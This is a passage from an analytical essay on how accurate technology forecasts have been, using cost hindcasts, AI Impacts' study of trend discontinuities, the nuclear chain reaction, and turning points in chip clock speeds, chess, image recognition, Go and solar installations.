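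Survivorship raises some of these figures too, because people prefer to grade forecasters who became famous, and few would now grade an obscure one who had been wrong about everything. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that about 80% of the predictions in H. G. Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) were at least partly right. Selection can also happen within a list of forecasts. The first check of Japan's 1971 survey, by the government institute NISTEP, covered 530 of 644 topics and found 64% at least partly realised, but it seems to have included topics due after 1991 only if they had already come true.

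### Testing a trend rule on past costs

Cost forecasts are harder to grade leniently. Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts, up to 20 years ahead, for technologies ranging from milk production to DNA sequencing.

Statisticians call this trend rule a random walk with drift. It treats each year's shock as permanent, so if a shortage pushes this year's cost 10% above the trend, the model raises its forecast for every later year by 10%. The more traditional method draws a straight line through past costs and forecasts a return to that line. The random walk was more accurate on average, especially over short horizons.

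When a forecaster estimates the trend from five past changes, the error formula given earlier implies that the typical error is five times as large at ten years as at one. Future shocks account for most of the expected squared error at one year, but at ten years two-thirds of it comes from misjudging the trend at the start. A large miss at ten years may therefore be due more to a short historical record than to anything that happened after the forecast.

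The real squared errors were about twice what this formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond attributed the gap to momentum, in which part of one year's shock carries over into the next. If θ is the carry-over, the formula's τ + τ²/m, for a horizon of τ years and m past changes, becomes

−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)

and dividing by 1 + θ² keeps it in the same units as before. The value that best matched the errors was θ = 0.63. With m = 5, that gives 1.2 at one year and 51 at ten, against 1.2 and 30 without momentum, so the typical error grows about 6.6-fold instead of fivefold. The formula is only approximate for such a short record, and Farmer and Lafond used simulations for the actual tests.

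The weighted average of θ estimated from the cost series themselves, however, was only 0.25. Something other than year-to-year momentum may have enlarged the errors, and changes in trend are an obvious candidate. If so, the benchmark for ordinary times already includes some errors caused by trend breaks, and comparing against it would understate how much breaks add.

Comparing errors across technologies requires another adjustment because some costs fluctuate more than others. On a logarithmic scale, the yearly change in the US cost of milk typically differed from its average by 0.02, compared with 0.38 for DRAM memory chips. Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the recent variability of that technology's cost changes and by the growth in error expected at that horizon. If the model is right, the adjusted errors for every technology and horizon should follow the same Student distribution,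 which resembles a bell curve with fatter tails.

With θ = 0.63, the match was close, and the remaining differences were no larger than chance would produce. The tests rejected θ values of 0.25 and zero. At horizons beyond about eleven years, costs tended to be slightly higher than forecast.

Because of this fit, forecasters can use experience with many technologies to judge how wide a forecast's range should be for one of them. For a technology whose yearly cost changes scatter by about 10%, the formula gives an 80% range of about 18% either side of the forecast at one year, based on five past changes. At ten years, the range runs from a third of the forecast to three times as much. With 16 past changes, the ten-year range narrows to between half and double the forecast.

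Longer records also made the actual hindcasts more accurate. Farmer and Lafond tried values of m from 4 to 16, and errors fell with each increase. If trends had changed often, the older data would have been misleading and shorter records would have given smaller errors. This is good evidence that lasting breaks did not dominate the sample.

But the sample may have been unusually easy to forecast. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster at the start of those series could not have known which ones to remove. Most of the remaining series are for industrial chemicals and come from a book published in 1972, so they stop before the oil shocks of the 1970s.

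Computing hardware had some of the largest scatter in this sample, yet computing forecasts did best on the graded lists. Both results can hold because they involve different kinds of forecast. A prediction that businesses would use computers everywhere by 2000 comes true whether costs fall a thousandfold or a millionfold, but a forecast of a thousandfold fall in costs is off by a factor of a thousand if they fall a millionfold.

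### Crowds and the choice of questions

Delphi surveys are an early form of crowd forecasting, and a few other expert panels have long records. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 panel that predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen and the other nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right. Coin flips would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time. Kott and Perconti also cite TechCast, a long-running project that forecasts when technologies will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Its ten-year forecasts were typically off by up to three years in one direction and one year in the other. That is much better than the 38% success rate under the 30% rule would suggest, although TechCast apparently relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached 30%.

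Forecasts from tournaments and from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's probabilities, are easier to score because organisers write down in advance what will count as a yes. Comparing scores across horizons doesn't reliably show how fast accuracy falls, because people ask different questions about next month than about the next decade, and some of those questions are much easier.

A crowd that knows the exact odds of every event can still appear more accurate over one time horizon than another. If fifty questions that close next month are all toss-ups, the crowd will score 0.25 on them, where lower is better. If another fifty close in ten years and each concerns an event with a 2% chance, it can expect to score about 0.02, and would appear far more accurate about the next decade than about next month. If the odds were swapped, accuracy would appear to collapse over the longer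 horizon.

Following the same question as its deadline approaches avoids that problem, but accuracy can then improve just because less time remains. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, and the question is whether it will happen within five years. The right answer at the start is 41%, with an expected Brier score of 0.24. If four years pass without the event, the right answer is 10% and the expected score is 0.09, a large improvement even though forecasters have learned only that the event has not happened yet.

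Scores on long-range questions that closed early are also misleading. Suppose that in 2020 a crowd gave each of 100 events a 30% chance of happening by 2040, and that ten have already happened. Those ten questions can close now, but no question can close as a "no" until 2040. The crowd's Brier score on the ten closed questions is 0.49, which is worse than the 0.21 expected over all 100 if its probabilities are right.

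A fair comparison would score questions only after their planned closing dates and measure the crowd's skill against a naive forecast made on the same day. It would also follow the same questions over several years, as the Japanese surveys sometimes did. Four of those surveys asked when doctors would be able to stop cancer from spreading through the body. According to Yokoo, experts predicted 1993 in the 1977 survey, 1999 or 2003 in the 1982 survey, 2002 or 2005 in the 1987 survey, and 2007 or 2011 in the 1992 survey. The later surveys have two dates because two groups of experts answered. Each forecast put the advance 15 to 21 years away, and the expected wait was about as long in 1992 as it had been in 1977.

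## How often does technology leave its trend, and did anyone foresee it?

Lasting breaks from trend did not dominate the cost data that Farmer and Lafond tested, but most of that data was for industrial chemicals, and none of it was chosen for showing abrupt changes. Researchers at AI Impacts instead looked for technologies that seemed to have jumped and measured how far ahead of its trend each one was.

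### Ten jumps of more than a century

The researchers collected candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and members of the public, whom they offered a bounty for suggestions. For each candidate they chose at least one metric, such as the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day, and assembled its history. They then measured any jumps by how many years of progress at the earlier rate they represented. They called a jump of more than 100 years large. They called it robust only if they judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new point lay well outside any plausible continuation.

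AI Impacts searched 38 trends in 21 case studies for jumps of more than ten years' progress. It found 88, spread over 20 of the trends, and traced them to 63 events. Ten of those events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, a steamship | Ship size | About 400 |
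| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
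| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Some famous inventions did not clearly break from their trends. US deaths from syphilis did not fall abruptly when penicillin arrived. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but the data are poor. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

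Nuclear weapons are one example of a technology leaving its trend. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of it. *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), by Grace of AI Impacts, reports that ratings rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and that the first nuclear weapons then rated about 4,500. The earlier rise was two doublings, or one every 500 years. At that pace, the roughly eleven doublings from 2 to 4,500 would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts estimates about 7,000 years, using more detailed data.

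Those figures assume exponential progress. If progress is assumed to be linear instead, the old rate was 1.5 points per thousand years, and nuclear weapons arrived three million years ahead of the trend. The choice of metric matters just as much. Nuclear weapons were not clearly better than ordinary explosives per dollar, although the cost estimates are very uncertain.

The telegraph's jump is just as sensitive to how it is measured. It is 2,085 years for a message of 140 characters, but the 1858 cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship was faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic curve that fits the Royal Navy's ships.

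### Why the count is not a base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained a large robust jump. The researchers picked trends they expected to contain jumps, so this figure is not the chance that another technology will jump. AI Impacts treats it as a loose upper bound, but the true chance could be higher, because the researchers followed some trends only briefly and may have missed jumps outside those periods.

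Most of the jumps also came from an unusual kind of metric. Of the 88 jumps, 73 were in just 16 trends for product features, such as the size of ships. These features are desirable but aren't the main point of the product, and they can jump whenever someone is willing to pay. The *Great Eastern*, for example, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It ran at a loss for years, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for four decades.

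Measuring jumps in years also hides abrupt change in fast-moving fields. If a quantity doubles every two years, a sudden tenfold gain equals less than seven years of progress, too little for AI Impacts to record in the table. A hundred-year jump in the same field would require fifty doublings, or a gain of about a million billion times.

The count still gives a rough check on how much large jumps could matter. Averaged across the trends, large robust jumps came about once per thousand years, so a twenty-year forecast would have had about a 2% chance of including one, even in a sample chosen for its jumps. Sharp changes in the rate of progress were more widespread. They appeared in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one coincided with a jump. Grace suggested that a jump may therefore signal more fast progress to come, but called this a quick observation that needed checking.

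### Are the jumps real?

One reason for doubt is that the data are sparse. When book counts are a century apart, a single noisy count can look like a hundred years of progress. The test for robustness removes most such cases. Only 15 of the 63 events passed it, ten with jumps of a century or more and five with smaller jumps. The test depends on Grace's judgment of which trends were clear. Grace expected small errors in the data but would have been surprised if correcting them added or removed more than three of the ten large jumps.

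An analyst who can choose the metric, the period and the scale can also make any break look smooth. The atomic bomb looks ordinary when measured by cost per explosion, yet it transformed warfare because a single aircraft could carry enough energy to destroy a city. This is a strong objection to the claim that technology always advances smoothly, because nobody could refute that claim if its defenders chose the metric afterwards. The best answer is to fix the metric in advance to suit the forecast's purpose. An air force planning how many bombers it needs should measure destructive power per planeload, while a finance ministry should measure cost.

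A real jump can be foreseeable. Aircraft had been getting faster for years before 1919, but they could not set a transatlantic speed record until they had the range to cross nonstop. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could have crossed at its top speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. By 1919 aircraft were about four times as fast as the best liners, so the record jumped by all those years of improvement at once.

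Missiles followed the same pattern. An unpowered projectile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first missile to do it had to be far faster than any aircraft of the time. Grace argues that someone watching rocket speeds catch up with aircraft speeds could plausibly have predicted the jump. This argument is made in hindsight, and a written forecast from the early 1950s would be much better evidence.

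The standard theory of superconductivity, from 1957, misled experts. Physicists understood it to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at roughly that limit, and a year later a related one passed 90 kelvin. The 1986 jump was much smaller than the 1987 one and equal to 26 years of earlier progress, but it gave physicists a year's warning that the theory might not apply to this kind of material.

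### Forecasts before the nuclear chain reaction

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association in Leicester about 25 years of work on transforming atoms. *Nature* covered the talk five days later in *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), which describes hopes of getting power from such transformations as "the merest moonshine". By 13 September the Otago Daily Times in New Zealand had printed the remark in *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), under the words "A theory exploded".

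Rutherford's claim was probably narrower. The physics blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011) quotes the London *Times* of 12 September, in which Rutherford was discussing bombarding atoms with protons. He was right about that method, which on average used more energy than it released. In the *Times* version he also dismissed anyone looking for power in the transformation of atoms, but he gave no date or probability, so nobody can score the statement as a forecast.

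Rutherford may not have believed the broader claim. The historian John Jenkin, whom the blog post quotes, argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and deliberately played down the prospect because he feared a terrible new weapon. The *Nature* report slightly supports this, since it also includes a prediction that neutrons will prove a very powerful research tool.

That same month in London, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a way to use them. If a neutron split a nucleus and the split released two more neutrons, those could split two more nuclei, and so on in a chain reaction. Szilard patented the idea in 1934, although nobody yet knew of a nucleus that would behave this way. Chemists in Berlin discovered the splitting of uranium, or fission, only at the end of 1938.

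Grace studied Szilard's forecasts on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) credits Szilard with correctly predicting that a chain reaction was possible, that it could produce bombs thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and that such bombs could matter in the conflict with Germany. The earlier trend in explosives would have suggested only a slight improvement on the best chemical ones. Szilard therefore predicted the size of the break very well, using physics that the trend left out. The successes listed in the report do not include a date for the first bomb.

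Other leading physicists were much more doubtful. Early in 1939 Szilard asked Isidor Rabi what Enrico Fermi thought of the idea. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!", meaning that he saw a chain reaction as a remote possibility, which he put at 10%. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It*, retells the story. The 10% comes from Szilard's memory, in *Reminiscences* (1968), published after his death. Szilard also recalled that Fermi thought it conservative to play the possibility down, so the figure may have reflected caution about making claims as well as a judgment of the odds.

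Taken at face value, Fermi's forecast has a Brier score of 0.81, which is very bad. But the evidence soon changed. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, describes experiments in March 1939 by Szilard, by Fermi and by a French team. All three found that uranium released about two neutrons for each one it absorbed. Fermi then worked with Szilard to produce a chain reaction, and Anderson, a physicist on the team, dates the first self-sustaining one to 2 December 1942.

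### Wilbur Wright and the fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used the nuclear story and one about flight to argue that people rarely see a major technology coming. He wrote that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. The brothers flew in 1903. Wilbur's remark is weaker evidence than a printed forecast because it was private and is known only from later retellings. He also kept building aircraft afterwards, which fits awkwardly with the remark.

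Yudkowsky argues that "fifty years" often means only "I don't see how to do this". People feel that way when an invention is fifty years away, and they may still feel that way when it is two years away. The date also depends on what the best-informed team knows, and everyone else is likely to know less than Wright or Fermi did. People judge difficulty by their current tools, but the inventors will have better ones. Yudkowsky concludes that people can rarely forecast timing with confidence more than a year or two ahead.

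Part of the evidence came from a panel of well-known AI researchers who agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, was far off. Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive feat they were confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two offered tentative answers. One said that no program would reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. A recent result had been 50 to 60%, and within months a program reached about 70%. The prediction still held, but by a much smaller margin than the panellist probably expected.

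The title refers to a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time, but in five of the eight groups of three, nobody did. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially safe to leave, and that no development in AI will do the same for people worried about AGI.

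In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but not with this part. People often fail to act even when a real alarm sounds. In a filmed rerun of the experiment with an alarm ringing, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats. Societies have also acted without any single decisive signal. For example, governments banned the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer after concern grew among scientists. Grace expects evidence and discussion about AGI to keep developing until it arrives, whereas Yudkowsky expected people to remain about equally uncertain until very shortly before then.

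The nuclear case partly supports both Grace and Yudkowsky. By MIRI's account, the French team's published results led several countries to start weapons programmes, so governments acted on incomplete evidence years before anyone had a working chain reaction. But most of the public learned about atomic bombs from the news of Hiroshima. Grace's reply is mainly about whether people will act in time and largely doesn't address Yudkowsky's claim about forecasting dates.

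A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's essay raises a more direct difficulty for that claim. Someone rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one should always expect to need twenty more rolls, and that forecast is as good just before the one appears as at any other time. Likewise, if an invention has a 2% chance of arriving each year, the average wait is fifty years. An inventor who says "fifty years" is then exactly right, yet the invention has a 4% chance of arriving within two. If a hundred inventors said the same about a hundred such inventions, about four would look as wrong as Wilbur Wright did.

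Nobody has counted the other ninety-six. Yudkowsky accepts that people were also saying "fifty years" when it was true, but few people repeat those forecasts because they make dull stories. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) compares the history of the atomic bomb to another traveller's account of a nearby country, which can warn of dangers but is not a map. The stories of Fermi and Wright show that leading experts can be badly wrong shortly before a break, and Szilard's shows that someone can foresee its nature years ahead, but they don't show how often either happens.

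## What happened to forecasts around turning points in computing?

Among the forecasts that Albright had experts grade, those about computing had the best record, with about 80% passing, so a collapse in their accuracy when a trend changes would be a serious problem for forecasting. Dated forecasts exist for four episodes: the end of rising chip speeds, and the first computers to beat the best humans at chess, to label photographs well, and to beat the best humans at Go. Almost none of the forecasters gave ranges with stated probabilities, so their coverage is unknown, but their errors and skill can often be calculated.

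### Moore's two forecasts

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore forecast that one chip might hold 65,000 components by 1975. The most complex chips at the time had 50 or 60. Moore later explained in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995) that the component counts of the few chips made before the forecast fell close to a line that doubled every year. He extended the line by ten years, which meant a roughly thousandfold increase, and did not expect much precision. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that the forecast held up.

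In 1975 Moore revised his forecast to a doubling every two years, according to WikiChip, an online encyclopedia of chips. Complexity had roughly doubled every year until then, so he was forecasting a break in the trend before it was visible. Starting from 65,000 components, the new rate implies 68 billion by 2015. An article of about that date, linked by MacSurfer, gives 4.3 billion transistors for a high-end Intel server chip. Moore's forecast was therefore about 16 times too high after forty years, a log error of −2.8. Yearly doubling would have given 71 million billion, a log error of −16.6, so the revision's skill over the old trend (the reduction in the size of the log error) was about 83%.

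### Clock speeds

A processor works in steps, and its clock speed is the number of steps per second. Smaller transistors also switched faster, and Farmer and Lafond note that people soon applied Moore's law to computing speed. Clock speed followed a steady trend for a long time. Gruener, in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*, gives 5 MHz for Intel's 8088 chip of 1979 and 3.8 GHz for its fastest chip of 2004, an increase of about 30% a year.

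The industry's own forecasts appeared in *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001), which set targets up to fifteen years ahead. It forecast clock speeds of 5.2 GHz for 2005, 11.5 GHz for 2010 and 28.8 GHz for 2016. The 1999 edition had a lower forecast for 2005, 4.15 GHz, according to Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001).

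Other forecasts of clock speed were bolder. Around the launch of Intel's Pentium 4 in 2000, the hardware site AnandTech expected the design to reach 8 to 10 GHz within five years. It argued in *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* that the previous design was on course for a nearly ninefold increase. In early 2003 Intel unveiled a chip called Tejas. TechSpot reports that Intel intended to launch it the following year at 7 GHz or more. *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*, a book chapter written when the record was slightly above 3 GHz, forecast 10 GHz in another five years.

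Intel cancelled its Tejas chip in May 2004. An early sample had needed 150 watts at only 2.8 GHz. That October, Intel dropped a planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 (The Register, 2004). The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) dates the end of rising clock speeds to 2007. Readers commenting on the AnandTech article listed 5 GHz chips from IBM in 2007 and AMD in 2013, so judging the later forecasts against 5 GHz is fair, if slightly generous.

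| Forecast | Forecast speed (GHz) | Outcome (GHz) | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITRS 1999, for 2005 | 4.15 | 3.8 | −0.09 |
| AnandTech, about 2000, for 2005 | 8 to 10 | 3.8 | −0.74 to −0.97 |
| ITRS 2001, for 2005 | 5.2 | 3.8 | −0.31 |
| ITRS 2001, for 2010 | 11.5 | 5 | −0.83 |
| ITRS 2001, for 2016 | 28.8 | 5 | −1.75 |
| Intel's Tejas plan, 2003, for 2004 | 7 | 3.8 | −0.61 |
| ITRS 2007, for 2016 | 9.2 | 5 | −0.61 |

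The errors are larger than the horizon explains, though less dramatically than the missed 10 GHz suggests. For a technology whose yearly changes scatter by about 10%, Farmer and Lafond's basic formula gives typical log errors of 0.71 at nine years and 1.10 at fifteen. The 2001 roadmap missed by 0.83 and 1.75. This is a rough comparison, because the formula describes trend forecasts of costs. The Tejas plan stands out much more. It missed by 0.61 after about a year, when 0.15 would have been typical, and Intel had better information about its own chips than any outsider did. (It was also an unusually ambitious plan, which is partly why people remember it.)

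The roadmap's skill depends on which naive forecast it is compared with. Growth of 30% a year from the roadmap's 2001 figure of 1.7 GHz gives 18 GHz in 2010 and 87 GHz in 2016. The roadmap was more accurate than that, with skill of 35% for 2010 and 39% for 2016. A forecast of no change from 1.7 GHz has a log error of 1.09 in both years, so the roadmap was more accurate than this forecast for 2010 and less accurate for 2016.

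The forecast made after the stall is more embarrassing than the one made before it. ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007) cut expected growth in clock speed from 17% a year to 8%, citing the recent slowdown. Its figure for 2007 was 4.7 GHz, and a forecast of the same speed for 2016 would have been off by about 6%.

### Why speed stopped and transistor counts did not

In 1974 the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in proportion. National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains the result. Suppose every dimension and the voltage fall by a factor κ, typically 1.4 per generation. Then κ² times as many transistors fit in the same area, and each can switch κ times as fast. The energy of one switch depends on capacitance, which falls by κ, and on the square of the voltage, which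 falls by κ². The heat produced per square millimetre is the product of all three effects:

κ² (transistors) × κ (speed) × 1/κ³ (energy per switch) = 1

Chips could therefore become denser and faster without becoming hotter. But if the voltage stays constant, energy per switch falls only by κ, and the product becomes κ², or about 2. The heat from each square millimetre then roughly doubles with every generation, and air cooling can remove only about 130 watts from a chip.

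Voltage stopped falling because a transistor needs a lower threshold to switch at a lower voltage, and a lower threshold makes it leak more current when off. Designers had also raised clock speeds faster than Dennard's rule assumed, which used up some of the cooling capacity. Kahng (2002), in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, attributed half of each doubling in speed to smaller transistors and the other half to doing less work in each clock cycle, which was nearing its limit. Kahng, who chaired the roadmap's design group, told an audience in June 2002 that clock speed would no longer double with each generation.

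So the roadmap already reflected one of the two problems, and the 17% growth it kept was the part that came from faster transistors. It still projected that high-performance chips would run at 0.6 volts in 2010 and 0.4 volts in 2016. The 2007 edition raised those figures to 1.0 and 0.8 volts. Because energy depends on the square of the voltage, each switch would use about 2.8 times as much energy as projected for 2010 and 4 times as much for 2016. This is a clear case of extrapolating the wrong quantity, because speed had risen smoothly for decades but could keep rising only if voltage kept falling.

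Engineers had known about the leakage for thirty years. Dennard's 1974 paper mentions it, according to *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, an online review of the evidence. In 1995 Dennard and two colleagues concluded that it would remain fairly harmless up to 2004, the last year their paper covered. In 2000 Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues forecast smaller gains in clock speed and slower growth in performance in *Clock Rate versus IPC*, partly because wires were not improving as fast as transistors. The slowdown was therefore predictable in principle, and some people did predict its direction.

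But the same engineers also gave warnings that did not come true. The 1999 roadmap described a "Red Brick Wall" of problems without known solutions that could stop transistors from shrinking by 2005, and the 2001 edition brought the date forward to 2003. Manufacturers overcame these problems, partly with a new insulating material that Intel brought to market in 2007. According to the review, it was easy to foresee the problems but not which workarounds would succeed. Someone who believed every warning in 2001 would have correctly predicted what happened to speed but not to transistor counts.

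Transistor counts stayed forecastable. The 2001 roadmap projected 2.2 billion transistors for a high-performance chip in 2010, 4.4 billion in 2013 and 8.8 billion in 2016, and the 2007 edition kept all three numbers. Interpolating gives 7.0 billion for 2015, against 4.3 billion in the Intel server chip, a log error of −0.49 after fourteen years. Doubling every two years from the roadmap's 2001 figure would have given 35 billion and a log error of −2.1. The roadmap's skill relative to that baseline was about 77%, because it projected a doubling only every three years. One chip is weak evidence, and a manufacturer can raise the count by making a bigger chip. Still, adding transistors did not require lower voltages in the way that raising speed did, and designers could use the extra transistors for several slower processors instead of a single fast one.

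The roadmap was also partly a plan. Kahng listed "requirement" versus "prediction" among its tensions, and equipment suppliers used it to decide what to develop and when, so its forecasts of smaller transistors were partly self-fulfilling. But coordination can't fully explain the accurate counts, because the same companies also coordinated around the clock speed forecasts, which were less accurate. Agreement between forecasters is also less impressive than it looks, because some of them used the roadmap's figures. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a chart by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, took its figures for 2001 to 2016 from the roadmap, according to its source note.

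### Chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. As a forecast of waiting time, their prediction has a log error of 1.39.

Simon and Newell had almost nothing to extrapolate from, so their forecast rested on an opinion about how hard chess was. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the first published program that could play a full game dated from 1951, and its author, Alan Turing, had worked out its moves on paper. The chess master David Levy did better. In 1968 he bet several AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet.

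By the 1980s there was a trend in the performance of chess programs. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated programs by playing them against each other, and AI Impacts found that the best rating rose steadily from 1984 to 2018, with no jump equal to ten or more years of progress. In 1990, Kurzweil extrapolated the improvement in chess programs and predicted that a computer would beat the best humans by 2000. If we read that as a ten-year wait, the log error is only −0.36.

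Deep Blue's win was therefore a turning point only for the public, since computers' playing strength had been rising steadily when it passed that of the best human. Forecasting the date of such a crossing is harder than forecasting the programs' ratings, because it also requires knowing the human level on the same scale. If programs gain 50 rating points a year, and ratings earned against other computers are 100 points too high compared with ratings earned against people, the predicted date will be two years too early. The Swedish ratings were also limited for this purpose because they measured programs on standard hardware, while Deep Blue was a custom-built IBM machine.

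The only notable jump in the ratings came in 2008 and equaled about four years of progress. A much stronger program, Rybka 3, took the lead at about the same time as the association moved some programs to faster computers, so part of the jump came from the change in testing hardware.

### Image recognition

Programs in the ImageNet contest labeled photographs, and an answer counted as wrong if the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. The lowest error rate was 28.2% in 2010, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, and about 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet got 16.4% wrong, or 15.3% in a version trained on extra images. Its best rival got about 26% wrong.

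A forecaster who extended the earlier improvement by one year would have expected an error rate of 23.6%, a log error of −0.36. A forecast of no change does slightly worse, at −0.45. It is impossible to say whether these errors are abnormal for a one-year forecast, because there was only one earlier yearly change in the contest and Farmer and Lafond's formula needs at least four. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that the jump was worth three years of progress if the error rate falls linearly, or six if the reciprocal of the error rate rises linearly. Two earlier data points are too few to choose between these assumptions.

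The evidence for what researchers expected comes mostly from their reactions. Manning's *The AlexNet Moment*, a textbook chapter, describes earlier scepticism about neural networks and a research community stunned by AlexNet's result. This is good evidence that researchers were surprised, but it can't show how accurate their forecasts were, because nobody can score expectations reported only afterwards. The error rate was the right thing to measure, and the researchers had not obviously ignored a trend. But the short record of error rates came from hand-designed methods that neural networks were about to outperform.

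Forecasts made just after AlexNet of when programs would match people would have depended heavily on the assumed pace of improvement. The better of two people who tried the task had an error rate of 5.1%. Starting from 16.4%, programs would have reached that level in about 2025 at the 2010–11 pace, but by the 2015 contest at the 2011–12 pace. The 2015 winner did get below it, at 3.6%. In hindsight, AlexNet was a modest jump and the start of a much faster trend. A cautious analyst who waited for a third fast data point would have recognised the new trend only about a year before programs beat the human score.

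### Go

Go has far more possible moves than chess, and Go programs stayed weak for much longer. In March 2014 the program Crazy Stone beat a top professional, but only with a head start of four stones. That spring its creator, Rémi Coulom, guessed that a program would win without a head start in about ten years. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in two years. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, widely regarded as the strongest player of the time, four games to one, as Vazquez Nunez recounts. Coulom's guess has a log error of −1.61.

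Extrapolation would probably have done better. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* puts the results of games between people and programs on a common scale, where one amateur grade equals one stone. A four-stone handicap counts as three and a half stones, and the best professionals rank as amateur 9-dan. On this scale, Crazy Stone was playing at about 5.5-dan, three and a half stones below the best professionals. The leading program at the end of 1997 was at about 6-kyu, ten and a half grades below Crazy Stone.

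Spreading that gain evenly over the sixteen years gives 0.65 grades a year, which would have closed the gap in mid-2019. But progress was probably uneven. According to the site, faster processors did little for Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, when a new search method made extra computing power useful again. If all the gain had come after 2006, the pace would have been about 1.4 grades a year and the gap would have closed in mid-2016. The true recent pace was presumably between these two. Single games are noisy evidence of strength, but even if Crazy Stone was a full stone weaker than its win suggests, the gap would have closed in about eight years at the slower pace and three and a half at the faster one.

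On this calculation, the expert's forecast was less accurate than a trend rule. The trend in Go deserved more weight than it got, whereas the clock-speed forecasters trusted a trend whose physical basis was failing. However, the Go forecast was one offhand guess by a programmer who said he disliked making predictions, so it is weak evidence of expert opinion.

The trend in past programs could not have shown forecasters the new method or the increased spending that followed. Late in 2014, Go programmers began to use the kind of neural network that had won at ImageNet. At one event in November 2014, programs ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips in October 2015. Some of AlphaGo's lead came from a large company's decision to pay for that hardware.

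Lee Sedol made his forecast during the turning point, predicting that he would beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1. He could study the games from October, when AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0, and its play in them did not look strong enough to beat him. But those games were five months old by the time of the match, and AlphaGo had kept improving.

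## What happened to forecasts around turning points in energy?

Energy forecasts are easier to score than the surviving guesses and company plans about computing, because government agencies publish numerical energy projections every year. Two of the most influential sets come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, and the US Energy Information Administration (EIA).

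### Solar installations

The IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* projects how much solar capacity the world will add each year, in gigawatts (GW). Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, describes a pattern that the researcher Auke Hoekstra made famous in a chart. Each edition started from the latest actual figure and projected about the same amount for every later year, and the next edition did the same from a higher figure.

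In 2018 the world was adding about 100 GW of solar capacity a year. The IEA's main scenario that year had additions falling to 90 GW a year by 2035, according to *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) in the trade publication pv magazine. Additions instead reached 553 GW in 2024, according to PV Tech's *World adds 553GW of solar capacity in 2024 as energy demand grows*. If we read the scenario as a forecast of 100 GW for 2024, its log error after six years is 1.71.

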